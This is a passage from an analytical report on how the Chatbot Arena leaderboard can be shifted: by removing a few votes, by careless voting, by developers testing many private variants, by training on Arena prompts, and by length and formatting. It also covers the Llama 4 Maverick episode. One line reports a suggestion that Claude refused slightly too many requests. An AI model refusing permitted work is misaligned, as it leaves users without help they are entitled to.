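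The gap was tiny. If the 0125 version had been in about 1,800 battles, the average for a model in this dataset, removing two surprising defeats would have raised its rating by less than one point.

### Removing, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, they changed the leader with 5 removals, 3 reversals or 9 additions. A reversal has the most effect because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

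| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
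| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The last three columns come from the later paper, which stopped searching at 5% of each dataset. The basketball result shows that close competition at the top is enough to cause the weakness, even without chatbots or careless voters.

Adding nine battles to Arena's data changed the leader even when the higher-rated model won all nine. Which models meet can therefore decide a near-tie, even if every vote goes as expected. Arena chooses the pairings, and it changed its sampling weights as it added and retired models, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Neither paper included Arena's correction for unequal sampling, which would raise the influence scores of votes in rare pairings.

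The two papers disagree about how many removals Arena needs, even though both used the same votes and counted ties as Arena does. They also disagree about basketball, where ties can't be the reason because there are none. The most likely explanation is that the later paper's search sometimes missed smaller sets of votes. In six of the seven datasets, it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many removals as reversals, but for WebDev Arena it needed 179 removals and only 12 reversals. The earlier paper's figure for WebDev Arena, 18 removals, fits the usual pattern much better. For Arena, two removals is the better figure, unless the papers fitted the ranking differently in some way they don't report.

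Ties do matter in the first paper, however. An earlier draft left them out, which reduced the Arena data to 39,716 votes. The 0125 model then came first, and changing the leader required removing nine votes. An analyst could therefore change the leader just by choosing how to count ties, without selecting particular votes to remove. One passage in the final paper still names 0125 as the original leader, but that must be a mistake, because removing a model's defeats can only help it.

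### Why MT-Bench is sturdier

MT-Bench is a set of carefully written, multi-turn questions that test reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Fifty-eight expert-level human judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 votes, or 2.74% of the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that so many removals were needed because the judges were experts and the questions were better.

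The evidence for the judges is weak. When a model judge replaced the experts on MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 verdicts, or 1.7%. With the experts' own votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove only 13 to swap the models in second and third place.

The gap between the models matters more. In the version without ties, MT-Bench's leader won 63% of its battles against the runner-up, while Arena's leader won 55%. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the second-placed model out of the Arena data. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

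Those 63 votes are only 0.1% of the Arena data, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast with MT-Bench, where the count was 92. An average model takes part in about 3% of the votes in Arena, which has 64 models, and in a third of them in MT-Bench, which has six. Most Arena votes therefore have little to do with first place. Good questions may still help by separating the models more clearly, but neither paper tested that separately.

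*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that experts and crowd workers ranked six models in the same order, although using expert judges might in other cases change the order without making it more stable. The study examined 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

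That stability was largely due to the small number of models. Jha estimated that switching from one group of judges to the other would have a 28% chance of moving at least one model on a list of six, an 86% chance on a list of ten and a 99.97% chance on a list of twenty. The estimate assumes evenly spaced models and extrapolates from only six, but a much longer list has so many close pairs that the order is very likely to change somewhere.

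### Worst cases and ordinary luck

Accidental losses are unlikely to consist of exactly the two worst votes. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes 100 times, and the leader stayed first in 77 runs. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of runs. In the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

Random removal has far less effect than targeted removal, but losing the leader in 23 of 100 runs is a lot for such a small cut. Removing a random share $f$ of the votes typically shifts an estimate by $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$ standard errors, which is 0.1 when $f$ is 1%. If 23% of these shifts overturned the lead, it was only about 0.07 standard errors, and analysts usually want about two before they trust a lead. The odds that the leader was really the better model were therefore only about 53 to 47, and an ordinary confidence interval would also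 have shown that the lead was uncertain.

Those intervals are calculated as if votes were independent draws from one population, but one person may vote many times, and similar people may ask similar questions. The worst-case test does not depend on that assumption, so it is most useful where the intervals are least reliable.

Arena's published ranks take the intervals into account and are harder to change. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ranks of this kind, they had to remove 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total, to change which models shared first place. That change only added another model to the leaders.

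Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the lower model to move so far above the higher one that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the two, and between 5 and 114 times as many in individual cases. These figures don't apply to first place, because the researchers chose the neighbouring pair in each dataset that came closest to meeting the condition. On Arena, that pair was the models in 22nd and 23rd place. Two removals swapped them, and 19 were enough to separate their intervals.

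The figure of 19 looks too low. Two evenly matched models with 1,800 battles each have intervals of about 16 points either way, so their intervals overlap until the models are about 32 points apart. Removing 19 votes could move them by about 7 points at most. Either these two models had far fewer battles than average, or the paper's intervals were narrower than usual. The real multiple may well be higher than 13, which would strengthen the reply.

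The order of the whole table is also much harder to change than its top place. After 30 carefully chosen reversals, the new Arena ranking still had a Kendall's tau correlation of about 0.985 with the old one, where 1 means every pair of models is in the same order. Only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had changed places.

### How to read a near-tie

A one-point lead means winning 50.1% of decided battles. Someone who picks the second model instead of the first therefore loses almost nothing on average, and would do better to compare prices or try both on their own work. The exact order matters much more to a developer who advertises first place, or to a bettor whose contract pays out on it. Broderick warns that if two or three votes decide the top place, buyers can't assume the leader will consistently do better in use.

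Some top places would take more votes to change. If the runner-up in November 2026 had 20,000 battles, closing the leader's 7-point gap would mean removing at least 200 votes, even if all of them were surprising defeats. Two models further down shared a rating of 1,512, so a single vote could decide which of them was ahead.

When a result is fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend that a site collect more votes on the models concerned, delay the update or report the result more cautiously. They advise against treating influential votes as invalid. This is sensible, because deleting those votes would distort honest data in the same way as the filter on improbable votes.

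### Careless and arbitrary votes

Voters on Arena are unpaid, and some may click without reading. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated this with the same public Arena votes. They treated the real votes as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random ones, and tracked three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
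|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. When the same share of votes deliberately favoured a model, all three rose by at least four places. Careless votes can therefore move a model about as far as some dishonest ones, but no one chooses the direction.

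Random votes don't favour any model in the long run. If a share $r$ of votes is random, a true win rate $p$ becomes $(1-r)p+r/2$, so 10% random votes reduce a 60% win rate to 59%. The gaps between models shrink, but their expected order stays largely the same. The changes in the table come mostly from chance among models with close scores, which is why Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. The experiment covered only three mid-table models, which together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. Nobody knows what share of real voters is careless, so 10% is an assumption.

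Careful raters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their highest score for any quality and pair of models was 27, and several scores were below zero. Even for GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-4o, no agreement score was above about 20.

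A site therefore can't identify careless voters just by checking whether they agree with others on single questions. Zhao and colleagues treat honest disagreement as evidence that two models are about equally good on such questions, not as noise. They suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because people agree more on overall rankings than on single verdicts.

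Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, turned a similar idea into a formula. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each voter $k$ a reliability $a_k$ and estimates it together with the models' strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid \text{voter } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A voter who clicks at random has a reliability near zero, and their votes barely affect the ranking. A voter who consistently prefers the weaker model has a negative reliability. The method sets aside people with too few votes to be assessed, then warns or excludes those with low reliability. In simulations, its scores were 30% as inconsistent as those from traditional Elo, but Arena had already abandoned Elo in 2023, so the gain over its current method is probably smaller.

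On a public site, the formula would also have two of the same weaknesses as the test for abnormal voters. Most people cast too few votes to be judged, and experts who rightly disagree with the crowd could look unreliable.

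## How developers can raise a rank without false votes

A developer can also raise a model's rank without false votes, by choosing which version to publish or by fitting the model to the tastes of Arena's users. The main study of these methods, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), covers about 2 million battles and the leaderboard history of 243 models. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and the project began when they noticed that one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

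LMArena objected to several of the figures, and the researchers revised the paper. When Singh, Nan and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they still made their four main charges, about private testing, unequal sampling, training on Arena's data and the retirement of models.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Arena tells a developer how each of its private variants scored, and only the model the developer releases appears on the leaderboard. A developer can therefore test many variants, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

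To find out how common this was, the Cohere-led team used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The team used it to ask the anonymous models who had made them, which also caused the platform to discard the battles. On the main leaderboard, the team found 10 private variants from Google, 7 from Amazon, and 27 from Meta just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The team found none from university laboratories. These counts rely on the models' own answers, and the answers from 14 more models never identified a maker.

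LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the company had favoured anyone. LMArena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Large laboratories submitted more, it said, because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had found only six of Cohere's, so it may have undercounted other companies' variants too.

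The researchers replied that Cohere had submitted these private variants for the study's experiments and had never tested any before. They also maintained that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Any developer who didn't know this could not have used the permission, even if everyone had it. LMArena's response partly supports the researchers, because it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants.

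### How much the best of many gains

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants that are all equally good. Chance makes some of their ratings too high and others too low, and the developer picks the highest. If each rating has a standard error of $\sigma$ points, the chosen one is too high on average by

$$\text{inflation}=e_N\,\sigma$$

where $e_N$ is the average size of the largest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27.

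| Equally good variants tested | Inflation with a standard error of 5 points | Inflation with 1,000 battles each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 11 | 25 |

Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 4,800 decided battles per variant. With 1,000 battles, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the standard error is 11 points. Testing 27 variants instead of 10 adds little inflation, so a modest cap on the number of variants would not remove most of it. A gain of 8 points would have been enough to put the second-placed model first in November 2026.

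The first version of the paper claimed a much larger gain, of about 100 points. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, pointed out that the simulation behind this estimate just drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the size of the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points.

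The revised paper simulates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. It now gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box still has the old figure of 100 points from 10 variants. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, it calculates a gain of 17.7 points using the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high for so few variants. The formula above gives 14, so the two sides are only a few points apart on identical variants. Most of their remaining disagreement is about variants that differ from each other.

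If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best one will on average score above the group's mean by

$$\text{lead}=e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad\text{of which a share } \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\text{ is real}$$

The paper's example has 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a $\tau$ of 20 points. The formula gives a lead of about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are due to luck. The researchers describe the whole lead as selection bias that never disappears. Statistically, LMArena has the better argument, because voters prefer the chosen variant and its rating correctly predicts future votes. LMArena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

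The 43 points are still an advantage over a competitor that tested only one model. The competitor's variants might be just as good on average, but it had to choose between them without knowing what Arena's voters liked. Whether the points also reflect better quality outside Arena depends on how well the votes measure that quality.

Cohere submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way, so LMArena was right that the difference was within ordinary error. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not all luck,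 but one pair of models is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

### What fresh votes can correct

Votes cast after the release played no part in choosing the model, so the selection doesn't inflate them. If Arena pools $n$ votes from testing with $m$ new ones, the inflation in the model's score shrinks to $n/(n+m)$ of its original size. A model chosen from 27 equally good variants with 4,800 battles each would start about 10 points too high. It would still be about 5 points too high after 4,800 new battles, and about 1 point too high after 43,000 new battles.

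LMArena wrote that the bias "vanishes rapidly", but its plan at the time would have removed only part of it. It proposed to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes. If a model already had 3,000 votes from testing, the 2,000 fresh votes would cut an inflation of 11 points to 6.6. A rating calculated from fresh votes alone would avoid this inflation from the start, but its confidence interval would be wider.

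Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that voters really prefer. They also come too late for the launch announcement, when a high rank attracts the most attention, and they can't correct the score of a tested version that the public never receives.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought LMArena's first reply missed the point. LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but this is what allows a company to choose its best result and hide the rest. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Readers could then estimate the inflation from the formula above and see whether all of a company's variants did well or only one of many.

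### Who gets the battles and the data

The second charge is that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. In the battles that the Cohere-led team collected, Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for any one model was 22% at xAI, 18% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a small start-up.

These maximum daily shares exaggerate the difference between companies. They come from samples of 100 to about 200 battles a day, and a company with many models has more chances of a high count on some day than Reka, which had only one model in the data. OpenAI's 34% came from the launch of GPT-4.5, when that model appeared in 34 of 100 battles. Still, chance can't explain a tenfold difference, and LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

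Extra battles give a model's developer more data, though they do not in themselves raise its rating, because the model can lose them as well as win them. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or ask for the 20% of their models' battles that LMArena's policy allowed. Private variants provide still more data, since each one takes part in battles as a new model.

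By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under restrictions, had received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena, which put the share of open models at 40.9%, complained that the researchers had counted only the fully open-source models as open. The two groups in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The other 119 models received 61.4%, or about 1.7 times as much data per model as the open ones, which is a clear advantage but a much smaller one than the maximum daily rates suggest.

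### Training on Arena's data

More data helps a developer most if future prompts resemble past ones. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Although most prompts are new, a developer can still learn a good deal about next month's prompts from last month's.

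To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each copy received the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team had compiled from its users' difficult questions. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

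| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent rating gap to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% improvement cited in the paper's abstract. Most of the gain came with the first 30%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, and the researchers conclude that the gains don't carry over to tasks outside Arena.

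LMArena correctly objected that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static test with no human votes. The rating gaps in the table only express the win rates in another form. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes models in general, and the match may be worse for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

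The experiment also can't show that the improvement is limited to Arena. MMLU tests knowledge that a model mostly acquires before this stage of training, so the score would probably have changed little even if the model had become a much better assistant. Open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test. If the training answers came from stronger models, some of the gain may also come from imitating better answers, which would help outside Arena too.

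The results support the claim that data resembling the test can greatly improve a small model's score on it, even without careful tuning. The researchers consider their estimate conservative because large companies have more of this data. But they have no direct evidence that any company trained on it, and a large model that already does well may gain less. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that LMArena considered it a good thing if such data helps developers satisfy millions of people. This defence assumes that answers that win votes also serve users.

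### Models that stop playing

Arena decides when to retire a model from battles, so retirement is more a platform policy that can favor some companies than a way for developers to climb the ranking. The researchers classed a model as retired if it averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. By that measure, Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The share retired was 80% for proprietary models, 88% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models.

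The paper describes all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but its other figures contradict this. It reports that 64% of the silent retirements were open models, which would be 131, but the leaderboard had only 124 open models. The percentages for the separate groups are consistent if 205 is the total number of inactive models, including those on the official list. About 167 would then have disappeared without notice, which is still far more than Arena had announced. In its response, LMArena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

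Retiring models can distort the ranking when users' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A model that retired early keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts, and its old battles still affect its opponents' ratings.

The researchers illustrated this by simulating four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D retired before the second task became common, B kept its wins from the first task and avoided losses to D on the second, so it ranked too high. Few real models are likely to reverse so sharply, and the researchers did not estimate how many places on the actual leaderboard were wrong for this reason. A second simulation showed that rankings also become unreliable when retirements leave groups of models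 with few or no opponents in common.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In one case, Meta combined private testing with a model fitted to Arena's voters. On the first weekend of April 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. The announcement advertised a rating of 1,417 for what Meta called "an experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

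Meta got its high score with a version of Llama 4 that people could not download. It disclosed in small print that it had optimised this version "for conversationality". LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder noted that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place drop makes the difference in points look larger than it was.

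Choosing the best of 27 variants would add only about 10 to 20 points through luck, so luck is unlikely to explain most of that drop. The two versions also answered differently. In the more than 2,000 battles that LMArena published, the tested version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. With style control, which adjusts statistically for length and formatting, the tested version fell from second place to fifth.

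At its release, the public version ranked 15th of 101 models on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. But a developer who chose it because of the 1,417 rating would have received a model that voters liked much less.

LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was a customised model, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what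 to do*.

LMArena promised to tighten its policy. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks of the score, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has retested it. These rules would have covered the Maverick case, but they depend on someone noticing that the models differ, which may be hard if the developer runs the model on its own servers and nobody else can inspect it.

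### The rules in late 2026

The Cohere-led team recommended five changes in 2025. Arena has clearly adopted one of them and part of another.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated number |
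| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable, or both worse and more expensive than others, with no quotas |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Each public model usually has an equal chance, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

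Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it comes from votes cast before the model's release, and keeps the mark until the model has enough new votes. In December 2025, LMArena still applied a similar mark only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time. That threshold made little sense, because picking the best of ten equally good variants inflates the score more than three quarters as much as picking the best of 27. Arena dropped the threshold in its 2026 policy, which is an improvement, but it no longer states how many new votes are enough or whether the old ones still count.

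Arena requires at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so private variants can appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers that voters see. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models. In its FAQ, Arena argues that companies would test many versions anyway, and that testing them on a public site gives ordinary people a say in which ones move forward. That is a fair argument for allowing the tests, but Arena could still publish how many variants each company tried.

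### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025, and in a January 2026 press release LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it worked with. Its annualized sales rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. An unhappy large customer can therefore cut its spending quickly.

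This gives Arena a reason to keep its customers satisfied while it ranks them against competitors that may pay nothing. Arena could help a customer without altering a score, by allowing it more private variants, sharing more data with it, or being slow to retire an old model. The policy leaves all of these to Arena's discretion and doesn't mention payment, so an outsider can't tell whether paying customers are treated differently.

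In Arena's defence, the public's votes determine the ratings, the code that calculates them is open, and LMArena said in 2025 that it treats all models the same. It also has a strong commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that buyers no longer trusted. No public evidence shows that a payment has ever changed a rank. The disputes over sampling and private variants began before the paid service existed, so pressure from evaluation sales cannot have caused them.

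The open code lets others check how votes become ratings, but not which variants Arena tested or how many battles it gave each company. Arena could answer much of the concern about favouritism by publishing, for each developer, the number of private variants, their share of battles, the amount of data the developer received and whether it is a paying customer. It could do this without revealing users' conversations or the details of unreleased models.

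## How length, formatting and tone win votes

A model can win honest votes with traits that don't improve the substance of its answers. A voter comparing two equally good answers may pick the one with headings and bullet points because it looks more thorough, or the friendlier one because it is more pleasant to read. If many voters do this, a developer can gain rating points by changing how its model writes, without making it more accurate or useful.

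In the summer of 2024, many users suspected that style was winning votes. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people found clearly better in use. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, looked at battles between the two. It noted GPT-4o mini's "distinctive list-and-line-breaks-style" and suggested that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

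Arena's team responded that August with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

### Adding style to the regression

For each answer, a program counts the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each battle, it then turns each count into a relative difference between the two answers:

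$$z=\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the counts for answers A and B. Dividing by the total makes the measure proportional, so a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises the differences so that the four traits are comparable.

The next step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

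$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}$$

The strengths $\theta$ have the same role as before, and each weight $\gamma$ measures how strongly one trait is associated with winning. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from the same votes. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, so it compares models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

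The formula gives each model its own strength, so a model that always writes long answers provides little evidence about the value of length. The weights come mainly from how answers vary from battle to battle. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual compared with their opponents', length gets a positive weight. The formula then also applies this weight to consistent differences in length between models.

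LMSYS estimated the weights three times, with different sets of traits:

| Trait | All four traits | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length affects votes far more than formatting does. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, length's weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent has a 56% chance of winning when the models are equally strong. This is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The same difference in lists adds about 5 points, in headings 4 and in bold text 3.

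Suppose model A's answers are twice as long as model B's, a difference of one standard deviation, and both models use the same formatting. If A wins 56% of their battles that don't end in a tie, the two models get equal ratings under style control. If A wins only 52%, B is rated 29 points higher, even though it lost more battles than it won.

### The models that moved

LMSYS applied the adjustment to the overall ranking and to a separate ranking for hard prompts. Several models could share a rank.

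| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard-prompt rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The small models from xAI and OpenAI fell furthest, and older, larger models rose. This fits the suspicion that the small models owed part of their rank to presentation. But a version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so style was not the only way to rank first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but LMSYS's own figures don't support that.

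A model's rank depends on which traits the formula includes, so there is no single correct rank. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and classify only how the chatbot wrote.

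Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones, positive answers won 59%, and negative answers won 36%. These figures may overstate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If the strongest models of the time were also the most cheerful, they would have won some of those votes for reasons other than tone.

Tone mattered much less in the regression, which separates these effects better. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Based on these weights, a very positive answer would probably beat a neutral one only a few percentage points more than 50% of the time if the models were equally strong and the answers had the same length and formatting. The tone weights grew when LMArena left length and formatting out of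 the regression, which suggests that the more cheerful answers were also longer or more heavily formatted.

The weight for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), but the tone weight may already include much of their effect. The judge labelled tone with the emoji left in, and LMArena's own example of a very positive answer contains several.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask for insults, for example with "Roast me", and vote for a model that provides them. But in LMArena's example of this tone, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model bluntly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The category seems to mix requested insults with justified corrections.

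In the example of a merely negative answer, the model tells the user off for an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then says that a girl has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this answer may have disliked the tone, noticed the mistake, or both. The regression has no measure of correctness, so it can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the mistake.

After making both adjustments, LMArena reported that Grok-3 and the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

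### What Arena shows by default

Arena now uses style control by default on its text leaderboard. Several records support this, although it isn't prominent on the main page. In August 2025, LMArena announced that its ranking of models that search the web would be an exception and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected votes differently there. In October 2026, the model directory LLM Reference described the style-controlled text ranking as the default view and listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527.5 points. Three weeks later, Arena's main text page showed the same model at 1,526.

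The November 2026 ratings are therefore style-controlled, so a 34-point lead means winning 54.9% of decided battles only if the two answers have similar length and formatting. A model that writes much longer answers than its rivals will win more often than you would expect from its rating.

Arena publishes four of its rankings, including the text one, both with and without style control, and has released their full history. Anyone can therefore check how far style control moves a given model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also includes style control in the method for a rival ranking.

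Arena's default ranking probably does not control for tone. LMArena promised in April 2025 to add tone control to all categories soon, but the changelog, which lists method changes since July 2025, has no entry for it. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released that July included token and formatting counts for style control but no tone labels, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

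### Why a weight is not proof of bias

Style control estimates which model voters would prefer if the answers looked alike. It does not show that people who prefer longer answers are making a mistake.

Arena uses the same technique to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left in some battles. Length is harder to judge than position because it can affect how good an answer is. A longer answer may contain padding, but it may also explain a difficult step or cover a case that the shorter one missed. LMSYS gave the example of a model writing out its working on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and can also make it better. The regression then attributes the benefit of careful reasoning to length.

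In the table of weights, lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS measured only formatting, but 0.031 when it also measured length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The weight for length could shrink in the same way if the formula included a measure of accuracy or completeness.

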